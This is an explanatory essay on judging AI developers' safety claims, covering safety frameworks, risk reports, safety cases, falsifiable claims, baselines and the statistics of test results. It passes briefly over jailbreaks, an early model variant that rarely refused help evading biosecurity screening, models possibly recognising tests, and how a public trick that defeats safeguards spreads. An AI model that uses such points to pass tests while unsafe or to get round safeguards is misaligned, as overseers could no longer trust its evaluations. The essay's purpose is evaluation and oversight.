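# What separates a genuine safety assurance from a reassuring statement by an AI developer

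## Reassurances, safety frameworks and safety cases

Companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, publish a great deal about safety, from a line in a press release to assessments of nearly two hundred pages. Outside readers cannot inspect a model's training or repeat most of the company's tests, so they depend on whatever means of checking the company gives them. A *reassurance* is a statement that a system is safe, or safely managed, that gives the listener no way to check it. A *safety assurance* consists of grounds for justified confidence in a stated safety claim, and someone other than the claimant can examine those grounds.

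Take an invented sentence, "our new model is safe to release", and suppose that a company conveys it in three ways.

When a company says in a press statement that its model is safe, perhaps adding that its experts tested it thoroughly, it asserts a conclusion. Customers and officials learn that the company is content with its own judgment, but not which dangers it considered or how much risk it still counts as safe.

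A developer may instead point to its safety framework, a previously published policy in which it promises to test every new model for certain dangerous abilities and to release only models that stay below a set level or have adequate safeguards. "Safe to release" then means that the model passed this procedure. An outsider can ask whether the developer followed its own rules and, separately, whether the rules were any good.

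Or the company may argue for the conclusion in a safety case. It might claim that the model, when offered through a website to registered users with filters running, raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by less than a stated amount. It would list the abilities an attacker would need from the model, report tests in which the model lacked them, and explain why a model that fails those tests would also be unable to give a real attacker the help they need. Someone who doubts the conclusion can then look for a step that does not hold.

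### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework, also called a frontier safety policy, is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model above that threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

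METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed such policies in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. The British government encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the AI summit it hosted that November.

Frameworks spread after the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed a set of voluntary commitments. According to AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a framework for severe risks before the following summit, in France. Each was to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it had chosen them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, the company would not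 develop or deploy the model. The signatories also agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," a requirement that bears directly on outside checking.

METR first compared the existing frameworks in August 2024, when there were three. By March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered those of twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Ten of these were among the original sixteen signatories, and Magic and Nvidia signed later. Several other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had no framework when METR compiled its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

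The twelve documents differ in what they cover. In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR found measures to limit misuse after release in all twelve, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. By then, legal requirements had begun to replace voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Companies have responded with fuller documents, although the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, still judged in its comparative grading of developers, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), that the frameworks had "weak teeth".

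### System cards and risk reports

A framework applies to the whole company and usually predates the model in question. To learn about a particular model, an outsider turns first to its *system card*, which the developer publishes with the model to report its test results and safeguards. System cards contain most of the published evidence about frontier models, but they may not state what overall level of risk the test results imply.

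A *risk report* is meant to answer that last question. It is a developer's periodic written assessment of the risks its models pose, with reasons. Anthropic made such reports a requirement in February 2026, and its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to publish one every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and some that it uses only internally. For each kind of catastrophe considered, Anthropic has to describe how a model might cause it, give the evidence on the model's abilities and behaviour, list the safeguards, and estimate the remaining risk. It must then explain whether, and why, the benefits justify that risk.

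Anthropic had tried the format a few months earlier. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

By August 2026, developers' safety documents had come close to formal argument. The chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report then lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

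Even so, a risk report does not have to conclude that the system is safe enough, whereas an argument that doesn't reach that conclusion is not a safety case. Anthropic's policy allows it to report that a model poses significant risk in absolute terms and still go ahead because the benefits outweigh the risk, or because competitors' models would impose much of the same risk anyway.

### Safety cases

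The term "safety case" comes from safety engineering, where it has a settled meaning. Kelly (2003) writes in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that the purpose of a safety case is to communicate a "clear, comprehensive and defensible" argument that a system is "acceptably safe to ...". The British consultancy Adelard uses a close variant. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra define a safety case as a written collection of evidence that shows, through sound and persuasive reasoning, that the system is "adequately safe for a given application in a given environment".

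Calling a system "acceptably" or "adequately" safe concedes that nothing is absolutely safe. The developer has to show that the risk is tolerable, which requires a stated standard of what is tolerable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative standard for a frontier model, in which the risk is unacceptable if the model has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. People who think that figure too strict or too lax at least have something definite to disagree about.

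The "given application" is the developer's intended use, and the "given environment" is the setting in which that use takes place. Kelly's example is a house brick, which nobody could prove safe for every possible use. For an AI model, the setting includes who can access it and how. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues assumes that anyone with a free account can use the model through the company's servers, while an automated assistant monitors for misuse and alerts staff. An argument based on those assumptions would no longer hold if the company put the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) online for anyone to download, because the assistant could not monitor the downloaded copies. The sketch also allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with the model. Once progress exceeds that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

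A company can comply fully with its framework and still have no safety case. To make one, it could argue that its model stayed below all the framework's thresholds, but Buhl and colleagues point out that it would also have to explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to release. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

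Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Offshore oil and the railways followed after the Piper Alpha platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. On Kelly's account, the operators in both cases had some knowledge of safety and some standards, but had failed to demonstrate that they had thought about safety systematically. Regulators had previously prescribed rules and accepted compliance as proof of safety. Now they asked operators to make the case that their own operations were safe. British defence standards also require safety cases, and the method has since spread to aerospace, self-driving cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

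Safety cases reached frontier AI in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a way to structure them for advanced models, and Buhl and her co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued for using them in company policy and regulation. The British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, adopted safety cases as a research programme. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote the idea into their safety frameworks.

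Safety engineers have had mixed feelings about the use of safety cases for AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers invoke the record of safety cases in other industries but leave out much of the method. Developers in those industries work on the safety case from the design stage until the system goes out of service. Most proposals for AI concentrate on release, and amount to saying that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence.

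Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the institute wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knew how to construct robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, so full and correct safety cases were still out of reach. A developer that calls a document about a frontier model a safety case may therefore be using the term loosely. Kelly had seen the same thing in older industries, where an operator could have a document called the Safety Case without having a compelling safety argument.

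### Sincere, true and checkable

A document's title does not determine whether it is an assurance. A long risk report whose decisive evidence stays inside the company may be mostly reassurance, and a press release with one exact, testable statement may offer a little assurance. A statement is sincere if the speaker believes it, true if the facts are as stated, and checkable if someone other than the speaker has the means to find out whether it is true. People easily confuse these three properties, for example when they conclude that a company's models are dangerous because they distrust its motives, or safe because they know and like its staff.

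Sincere statements can be wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, though to no higher than "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document, recounts that Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic could therefore have published the earlier rating in good faith even though it was too favourable, and readers could not have discovered the gap from outside.

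A statement can also be insincere but happen to be true. For example, an executive might fear that a model is dangerous but call it safe to protect a launch date, and the model might turn out to be harmless.

Even within a single announcement, some claims are easier to check than others. In October 2024, Anthropic's page of policy updates listed the points on which the company had fallen short of its first framework (Anthropic, 2026). It had promised to test its models every three months and had finished one round three days late, which anyone with the dates can check. The company added that all its lapses had "posed minimal risk to the safety of our models". This may well be true, and there is no reason to doubt that Anthropic believed it, but the company gave no measure of the risk and did not say what would have counted as more than minimal. For one lapse, in which it left out some basic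 techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, it referred to an internal report. Outsiders therefore have to take the company's judgement of the risk on trust, although it matters far more than the late test.

Some commitments are too vague for anyone to check, whatever access they have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them.

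Developers have fair reasons to withhold some information. A detailed account of how a model's safeguards work could help people defeat them, and training methods are trade secrets. Anthropic's policy lists both among its reasons for withholding passages from risk reports. A reviewer who reads the full text in confidence may still be able to check a claim that the public cannot. If nobody outside the company can check a statement, it may still be true, but it gives people who need to rely on it little more to go on than they had before.

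Someone who hears that "our new model is safe to release" can ask the company six questions. What exactly is it claiming? What evidence does it have? How does the evidence support the claim? What has the company committed to do if the facts change? Who besides the company has checked the claim? What will the company lose if the claim is false?

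## What a safety claim must say to be falsifiable

Evidence can count for or against a company's claim that its model is safe only if the claim is definite. A safety claim is *falsifiable* if the developer states in advance what observation would show it to be false. A company that waits until after a failure to decide what its claim meant can usually choose a meaning that the failure doesn't contradict. The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability famous in the 1930s as a test of scientific theories, because a theory compatible with every possible observation gives no information about the world. A falsifiable claim need not be false, or even doubtful. "Nobody has stolen this model's weights" may always remain true, but evidence of a theft would refute it.

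To make a safety claim falsifiable, a developer has to specify the system and its version, the harm, the users and the conditions they work under, the acceptable level of risk, the baseline for comparison, and the period for which the claim holds.

A falsifiable safety claim must specify which version of the model it covers. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026, OpenAI gave the biosecurity group SecureBio several variants to test, which had the same underlying model but different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant, which ran without the separate programs that screen for dangerous biology, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused all along. Until the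 update, the claim "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses such requests" was therefore true or false depending on the variant.

Samadi (2026) uses a slightly different list in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, asking whether readers can identify a claim's subject, its scope, the threat, the threshold, the evidence and the decision that depends on it. An auditor needs the evidence and the decision, but a claim can be falsifiable before anyone has gathered evidence for it. The baseline and the period should be listed separately, because developers often compare a new model with something else, and because models and attackers both change within months.

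A developer can spread all this across several documents. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported that the model had reached none of the company's Critical Capability Levels. Samadi points out in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026) that this statement is meaningful only alongside a separate report, where Google defines the levels and explains how it tested for them.

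### From "robust safeguards" to a claim a tester could refute

Release announcements often contain sentences like "We have robust safeguards against misuse". In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, Anthropic says Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse", which at least narrows the harm to two fields.

Suppose a company says only that its model has robust safeguards against misuse, and a tester then gets the model to write attack software. The company can reply that the tester used an old version, that it meant a different kind of misuse, that no ordinary user would try that hard, that anyone could have found the same software online, or that robust safeguards are not perfect ones. Each reply may be honest, but the original statement is too vague to rule any of them out.

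So the company first states that its claim covers version 2.1 of its model, as offered on its website with all filters running. A successful attack on that version then counts against the claim even if the company has released a newer one, but an attack on a copy with the filters removed does not.

"Misuse" still covers everything from spam to nerve gas, so the company narrows its claim to one harm, that a user obtains a working exploit (a program that uses a flaw in someone else's software to run the attacker's commands). A tester can check whether an exploit works by running it on a spare machine. If it works, the company cannot say that the model gave only general information. The narrower claim no longer covers fraud or biological weapons, which need separate claims.

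The claim must also specify the users and conditions it covers. The company names people with ordinary paid accounts and some professional experience of computer security, who spend up to eight hours on each flaw and may use any publicly known method of getting round safeguards. It therefore cannot dismiss a successful attack by saying that real users would not try so hard. If a foreign intelligence service broke the safeguards after six months of work, that would not refute the claim.

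Some of these people could write exploits without the model's help, so the company and the tester list 500 software flaws that users of this kind have failed to exploit with search engines and older AI models. If such users then succeed with version 2.1, the company can't say they would have succeeded without it.

The claim still needs a number for "robust", so the company now says that users will succeed with at most one flaw in a hundred. A single success does not refute that, so the two sides must agree on how many would. If the true rate is one in a hundred, a tester who tries all 500 flaws should expect about five successes. If the attempts are independent, chance would produce twelve or more in only about one in 200 such trials. The company can therefore agree in advance that twelve successes refute the claim, so that it can't later dismiss that result by saying that no safeguard is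 perfect.

Finally, the company's claim applies for six months from release, including against tricks that become public in that time. A failure in the third month counts against the claim even if the claim was true at launch, but a failure five years later does not.

The finished claim is: "For six months from release, people with ordinary paid accounts and some security experience will obtain working exploits for at most one in a hundred of the listed flaws, when given eight hours per flaw and any publicly known way around the safeguards on version 2.1. Twelve successes in 500 will show that we were wrong." The company can leave this out of its press release as long as it publishes it somewhere.

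A claim like this can still be trivial. If the company fills the list with flaws that no one could exploit, there will never be twelve successes. If the model's real danger is in biology, a claim about exploits doesn't address it. Readers still have to judge whether the company chose the harm, the users and the limit that matter, and how much evidence a passed test provides.

### Four claims that sound alike

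Developers report on dangerous abilities in a few stock phrases. Different facts would refute each one, though a casual listener may take them all to mean there is nothing to worry about.

"The model cannot do X" means that no attempt will succeed under the stated conditions, so a single success refutes it. Of the four phrases, it tells the listener the most and carries the greatest risk of proving the developer wrong. Developers have good reason to be wary of it. Samadi notes that OpenAI cautioned in its o1 system card that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more ability. A developer can more safely claim that the model cannot do X within ten attempts using a named set of tools.

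"We found no evidence that it can do X" describes the developer's search. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, states, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." (A jailbreak is a method of getting a model past its safeguards.) If an outsider had found such a jailbreak on 2 September, the sentence would still have been true, because it covers only what Anthropic had found by the day before. To refute it, someone would have to show that Anthropic already knew of one, and the proof would normally be inside the company. A developer that had hardly looked could truthfully write the same sentence. The statement is more useful if the developer adds who searched, for how long and with what access, because outsiders can then repeat the search.

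"We cannot rule out X, so we added safeguards" admits uncertainty and reports an action. Anthropic took this position when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Samadi, the company had not determined that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the stricter protections. One could refute the admission by showing that Anthropic already had enough evidence to determine whether the model crossed the threshold, and the report by showing that the protections were not running. Showing that the model can help with such weapons would refute neither. Listeners mostly want to know whether the safeguards work, and the developer has to claim and support that separately. The approach still has considerable merit as a policy, because the developer takes on the burden of safeguards without waiting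 for proof of danger.

"It adds little to what already exists" is a claim about *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) described Opus 5 as "not more capable overall than our most capable general-access model", which it named as Claude Fable 5. Tests in which Opus 5 did better than Fable 5 in every field would refute this. Better results in one field might not, even a dangerous one, because the claim is about overall capability. Proof that Opus 5 is dangerous would not refute it either, since Fable 5 could be equally dangerous.

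Claims of this last kind also allow risk to compound across releases. If a developer says that each of ten successive releases raises the risk by no more than 10% over the one before, all ten statements can be true while the risk grows to 2.6 times its original level.

### Sentences from three release documents

Anthropic opened its June 2026 release post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, by describing Fable 5 as a model "that we've made safe for general use". Readers can't tell from this phrase what evidence would count against it. Two paragraphs later, the company writes that its safeguards "trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions". This claim is falsifiable, since it would be false if a count of sessions over the weeks after launch came to 7%. But it measures how often the safeguards interrupt people, many of them with harmless requests, and not how many dangerous requests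 get through. A filter that never triggered would meet it. And because Anthropic holds the session records, outsiders could not easily check the figure.

Anthropic can fairly use a release post as a summary and leave the details to the system card, as long as the card contains a definite claim for the post to summarise.

In September 2026, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra*, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". It had earlier thought only that the model might reach that level. OpenAI explains that Astra, given "the right tools and access", can discover new security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. One good demonstration would confirm this claim, whereas it would refute a claim that "the model cannot do X". A failed attempt would not refute OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI could answer that the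 tester had the wrong tools. To make the claim falsifiable, OpenAI would have to name the tools, the target systems and the number of attempts.

This gap is less harmful than it would be in a reassurance. OpenAI's own rules require it to add stronger safeguards for a model at this level, so the admission places a burden on the company, although a warning about a model's power can also serve as advertising. A precise claim about how well those safeguards work would be more useful to readers.

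Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, as Samadi describes it, makes its claim in two stages. Before safeguards, the model's abilities in chemistry and biology had probably reached Meta's high-risk category. After several layers of safeguards, Meta considered the remaining risk acceptable for release in its Meta AI assistant. The claim identifies the system, the setting and the kind of harm, and it separates the model's raw ability from the risk of the finished product. A tester with a copy of the model without safeguards could refute the first stage. Whether the second can be refuted depends on what "acceptable" means. If it means only that Meta was satisfied, no attack on the assistant could prove it wrong. Testers could check it if Meta stated a limit on how often attackers succeed.

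### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the choice of baseline

The most testable statement from a fourth developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, concerns hacking. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish for anyone to download. Maier (2026) explains in the newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, and traced this to security material in two training stages. The company removed that material from both stages, kept the general coding tasks, and measured the difference.

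The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. Moonshot specified the versions, the harm, the conditions and the comparison. If someone repeated the test and the released version scored 95%, the claim would be false.

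News coverage simplified the claim. Baptista (2026) wrote in a Reuters report, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, that the company had "reduced the cyber-offensive capabilities of its newest model". Whether that is true depends on the baseline. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two further scores from the same in-house test.

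| Baseline | Its score | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 81%, is |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the filtering | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

K3.1 Pro has weaker hacking skills than the unfiltered model Moonshot could have released, but its score is still well over twice that of its predecessor, K3. Without filtering, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro; filtering reduced that rise by about a sixth.

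The right baseline depends on the question. A researcher testing whether filtering works should compare the filtered and unfiltered versions. Someone defending a hospital's computers cares about what attackers can do now that they couldn't do before. K3 is the better baseline for that person, unless attackers could already download a model as strong. In that case the baseline should be DeepSeek's model, and that comparison favours Moonshot.

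Moonshot used different baselines for coding and hacking. The announcement on its Kimi website measures progress in coding against K3 (61.2% against 55.95% on one in-house test) and reports "consistent gains in every domain". For hacking, it emphasizes the comparison with the unfiltered version. Either choice is defensible, but a reader who misses the switch will conclude that K3.1 Pro is worse at hacking than K3. Moonshot deserves credit for making the switch possible to catch, since the K3 figure comes from its own test.

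Anyone with enough computing power can compare K3 with K3.1 Pro, because the weights of both are public. But only Moonshot has the unfiltered version, so nobody else can confirm the 90.5%. NIST, the US standards agency, had already tested K3 on a different set of exploit tasks. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open model for such work as of June 2026.

Moonshot used another baseline to justify the release. Maier reports that the company did not want open models to push the limits of hacking ability, and that it said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A tester could refute this by running the exploit tasks on the best of those closed models and finding that none scored above 81%. Maier calls the argument serious but notes that outsiders cannot check a comparison on an internal test. The baseline also rises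 whenever closed models improve, so the same principle permits a more dangerous open release three months later. Equal ability also does not mean equal risk, because a company can add filters to a closed model or withdraw it, but nobody can recall downloaded weights.

### Precise claims about poorly understood risks

Many people who work on frontier models would object that these requirements demand more knowledge than anyone has. Nobody has seen an AI system cause a catastrophe, and nobody is sure which tests would predict one. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) reports that Anthropic concedes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it cannot yet specify in advance exactly which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, and commits instead to making a strong argument for safety. Precision also carries risks. A developer that commits to a particular test may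 train its models to do well on it, and a figure such as "0.3%" can suggest knowledge that no one has.

These are good reasons not to invent numbers, but a developer should still state what would change its mind. OpenAI did this for a risk it understood poorly, GPT-4o's ability to change people's political opinions. As Samadi relates, OpenAI set its thresholds before it saw the results and compared the model with articles, audio clips and conversations produced by humans. GPT-4o was rated low risk in voice but "marginally" crossed into medium in text. OpenAI was not fully confident about what the thresholds meant for society, but the test could still show that the claim of "low risk" was wrong, as it did for text.

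A developer can also state how much it doubts its own claim. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical and biological weapons, and added that it held this judgment "with some uncertainty". The admission is welcome, but readers cannot tell whether the company meant a doubt of 5% or 40%. It could have written that it saw a one-in-ten chance that a panel of outside specialists, given six months with the model, would disagree.

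One disagreement would not refute such a forecast, since unlikely things happen, but a series of them could. If a developer makes twenty judgments with 90% confidence each, about two should turn out wrong. If that confidence were justified and the errors were independent, six or more would be wrong in only about one in ninety such series, so readers who saw six errors could fairly conclude that the developer was overconfident. Twenty judgments need not take long to collect, because a developer assesses several dangers for each new model, and Anthropic alone announced new models in June, July, September and November 2026.

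Ratings in words can work similarly if the developer explains what would change them. In July, Anthropic described the risk from misalignment in Fable 5 as very low. By September, in the card for its successor, it had raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Evidence did count against the earlier rating, but readers can't tell from "very low" alone which incidents should change the rating, so they can't judge whether Anthropic raised it far enough or soon enough.

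Claims about rare catastrophes are harder to falsify. Buhl and her colleagues give an illustrative limit of one in ten million a year for a disaster with a thousand deaths. If the true chance were a thousand times higher for each of a hundred models, and they all ran for ten years, there would still be about a 90% chance of no disaster, so the track record would probably not expose the error. The developer has to break the claim down into parts that a test can contradict, such as the claim that novices fail at a certain laboratory step even with the model's help, and then argue from those parts to the whole. No one can write even these smaller claims about a danger that nobody has thought of. The most a developer can do is list the dangers it considered, so that others can see which ones are missing.

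## When test results support a safety claim

Suppose a developer has made a safety claim that a test could refute, and its model passes the test. Passing means producing the result the developer hoped for, which could be refusing a dangerous request or failing at a dangerous task. The pass supports the claim only to the extent that an unsafe model would have failed. If unsafe models pass as often as safe ones, the result is no evidence of safety.

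### Likelihood ratios

Statisticians express this idea as the *likelihood ratio*:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

C is the claim, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "if". The ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, anyone who learns of the evidence should multiply their odds on the claim by this number.

Suppose that 100 of 200 models are safe and 100 are unsafe. Safe models pass a certain test 95% of the time, failing occasionally because of a glitch or a badly worded question. If unsafe models pass 80% of the time, safe models are only about 1.2 times as likely to pass. Of the 175 models that pass, 95 are safe, so a model that passes has a 54% chance of being safe, barely higher than the 50% chance before testing. If a stricter test passes only 5% of unsafe models and still passes 95% of safe ones,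 safe models are 19 times as likely to pass, and 95 of the 100 models that pass are safe. The developer could make the same announcement in both cases, that its model passed.

A lenient test may still be worth running, because a failure is informative. Five safe and twenty unsafe models fail it, so a model that fails has a 20% chance of being safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposed reform of how engineers write safety cases, make this comparison a requirement. Evidence must not only support a claim but also "discriminate between a claim and its negation". They recommend weighing it with *confirmation measures*, formulas for how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim. One of these goes back to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and is simply the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

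log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Another, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, runs from −1 to 1. It is near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim:

[ P(E | C) − P(E | not C) ] / [ P(E | C) + P(E | not C) ]

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument about AI and cyberattacks. They describe two more measures, which compare belief in the claim before and after the evidence. Keynes's measure is log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ], and Eells's is P(C | E) − P(C). For the two tests above, starting from even odds and using logarithms to base 10, the figures are:

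| Measure | Unsafe models pass 80% of the time | Unsafe models pass 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 1.19 | 19 |
| Good | 0.07 | 1.28 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Keynes | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Eells | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Comparing belief before and after a test keeps people from crediting the test with confidence they already had. Someone who was already 95% sure that a model was safe will be about 96% sure after it passes the lenient test. They could honestly report 96% confidence "after extensive testing", although the testing added less than one percentage point.

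Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how much weight is enough, and in most cases they advise against putting numbers into the formulas. They think rough ratings such as "low" and "high" are enough to make an assessor consider how the evidence would look if the claim were false.

The hard part is estimating how often an unsafe model would pass. A developer can get some idea by running the same test on a version it knows to be unsafe. The refusals that SecureBio recorded from the fully safeguarded variants of GPT-6.2 Astra are some evidence of safety, because the same test had exposed an early variant with weaker protection. But a model with some other defect might still have passed.

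A developer can make up for lenient tests by running many of them, but only if unsafe models that pass one test are no more likely than other unsafe models to pass the next. In that case, ten passes with a ratio of 1.19 each would together give a ratio of 5.6 and raise the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 85%. If the same weakness in the tests lets unsafe models through all ten, the ten passes are no stronger evidence than one. Barrett and colleagues give the general rule that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising in light of the first, but not surprising if the claim is also true. For example, a company might watch for new cyberattacks both in criminals' chat groups and in security reports shared between firms. The two sources support each other to the extent that each would reveal attacks missing from the other.

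### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose testers send a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So 300 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, which still allows up to about 10,000 failures in a million requests. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

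A model that never fails is certain to get through the 300 requests without a failure, while a model that fails once in a hundred has a 5% chance, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 20. A model that fails once in a thousand has a 74% chance, which makes the ratio only 1.35. The result is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 10,000 in a million, but very little evidence against a rate of 1,000 in a million. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

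This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers sent 30 requests ten times each, and the model always responds to the same request in the same way, the test has only 30 independent trials. The upper bound is then nearly 10%, although the developer can still truthfully report 300 refusals out of 300.

The test requests must also resemble those the model will get in use. Suppose that one dangerous request in a thousand uses a trick that always defeats the safeguards. If the testers did not know the trick, none of their 300 requests would contain it, and the model would refuse them all. In use, it would fail on 1,000 of every million dangerous requests. The rate would climb once the trick became public, because people who want forbidden help copy what worked for others. A bound from random requests is therefore weak evidence about determined attackers, and a developer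 needs separate results from testers who were trying to break the safeguards. For either kind of test, readers need to know how many distinct requests the testers used, how the developer chose them, and how many times each was tried.

### Humanity's First Exam and the floor

A score also depends on whether the testers count a model's best, typical or worst attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The benchmark, which Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. Most people find the questions easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

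The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success in several attempts was enough, all five scored 100%. The researchers then required consistency. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that a model passes a family only if it gets all four variants right across repeated attempts. Under this rule, the average for the top five fell to about 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues call the best-of-several score a model's ceiling and the every-time score its floor. Across the 18 models, the gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

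A claim about safeguards depends on how the model behaves at its worst. "The model refuses to help with nerve agents" is false if it refuses on Monday and helps on Tuesday, or if it refuses one wording and accepts another. Someone who is refused can ask again. If a model refuses 97% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 26% chance of getting through, and fifty give 78%. Small failure rates also compound when a model works without supervision. At 97% reliability per step, a job with 23 independent steps is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

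When a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the relevant score is the highest the model can reach, because an attacker may need only one success. This is also the score least favourable to the developer's claim. Moonshot counted a hacking task as solved if Kimi K3.1 Pro managed it within three attempts, which suits such a claim better than a single attempt would.

*Humanity's First Exam* did not test safeguards, and its 86% is not an estimate of how reliably the best models handle everyday questions. The researchers built each family around a question that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries, and they chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and such mistakes may have little to do with whether a model refuses a written request. The benchmark does show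 that a model can score in the high nineties on single tries but have a much lower rate of consistent success. If a developer publishes only a single-try refusal rate, readers cannot tell how large that gap is for its model.

Rojas reports that the researchers calculated margins of error by resampling whole families of related prompts. Variants of one question tend to succeed or fail together, so treating all 544 prompts as independent trials would have made the results look more precise than they were.

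### Why an unsafe model might pass

Even a large, consistent set of test results is weak evidence of safety if unsafe models would have passed for reasons that can't be seen in the score.

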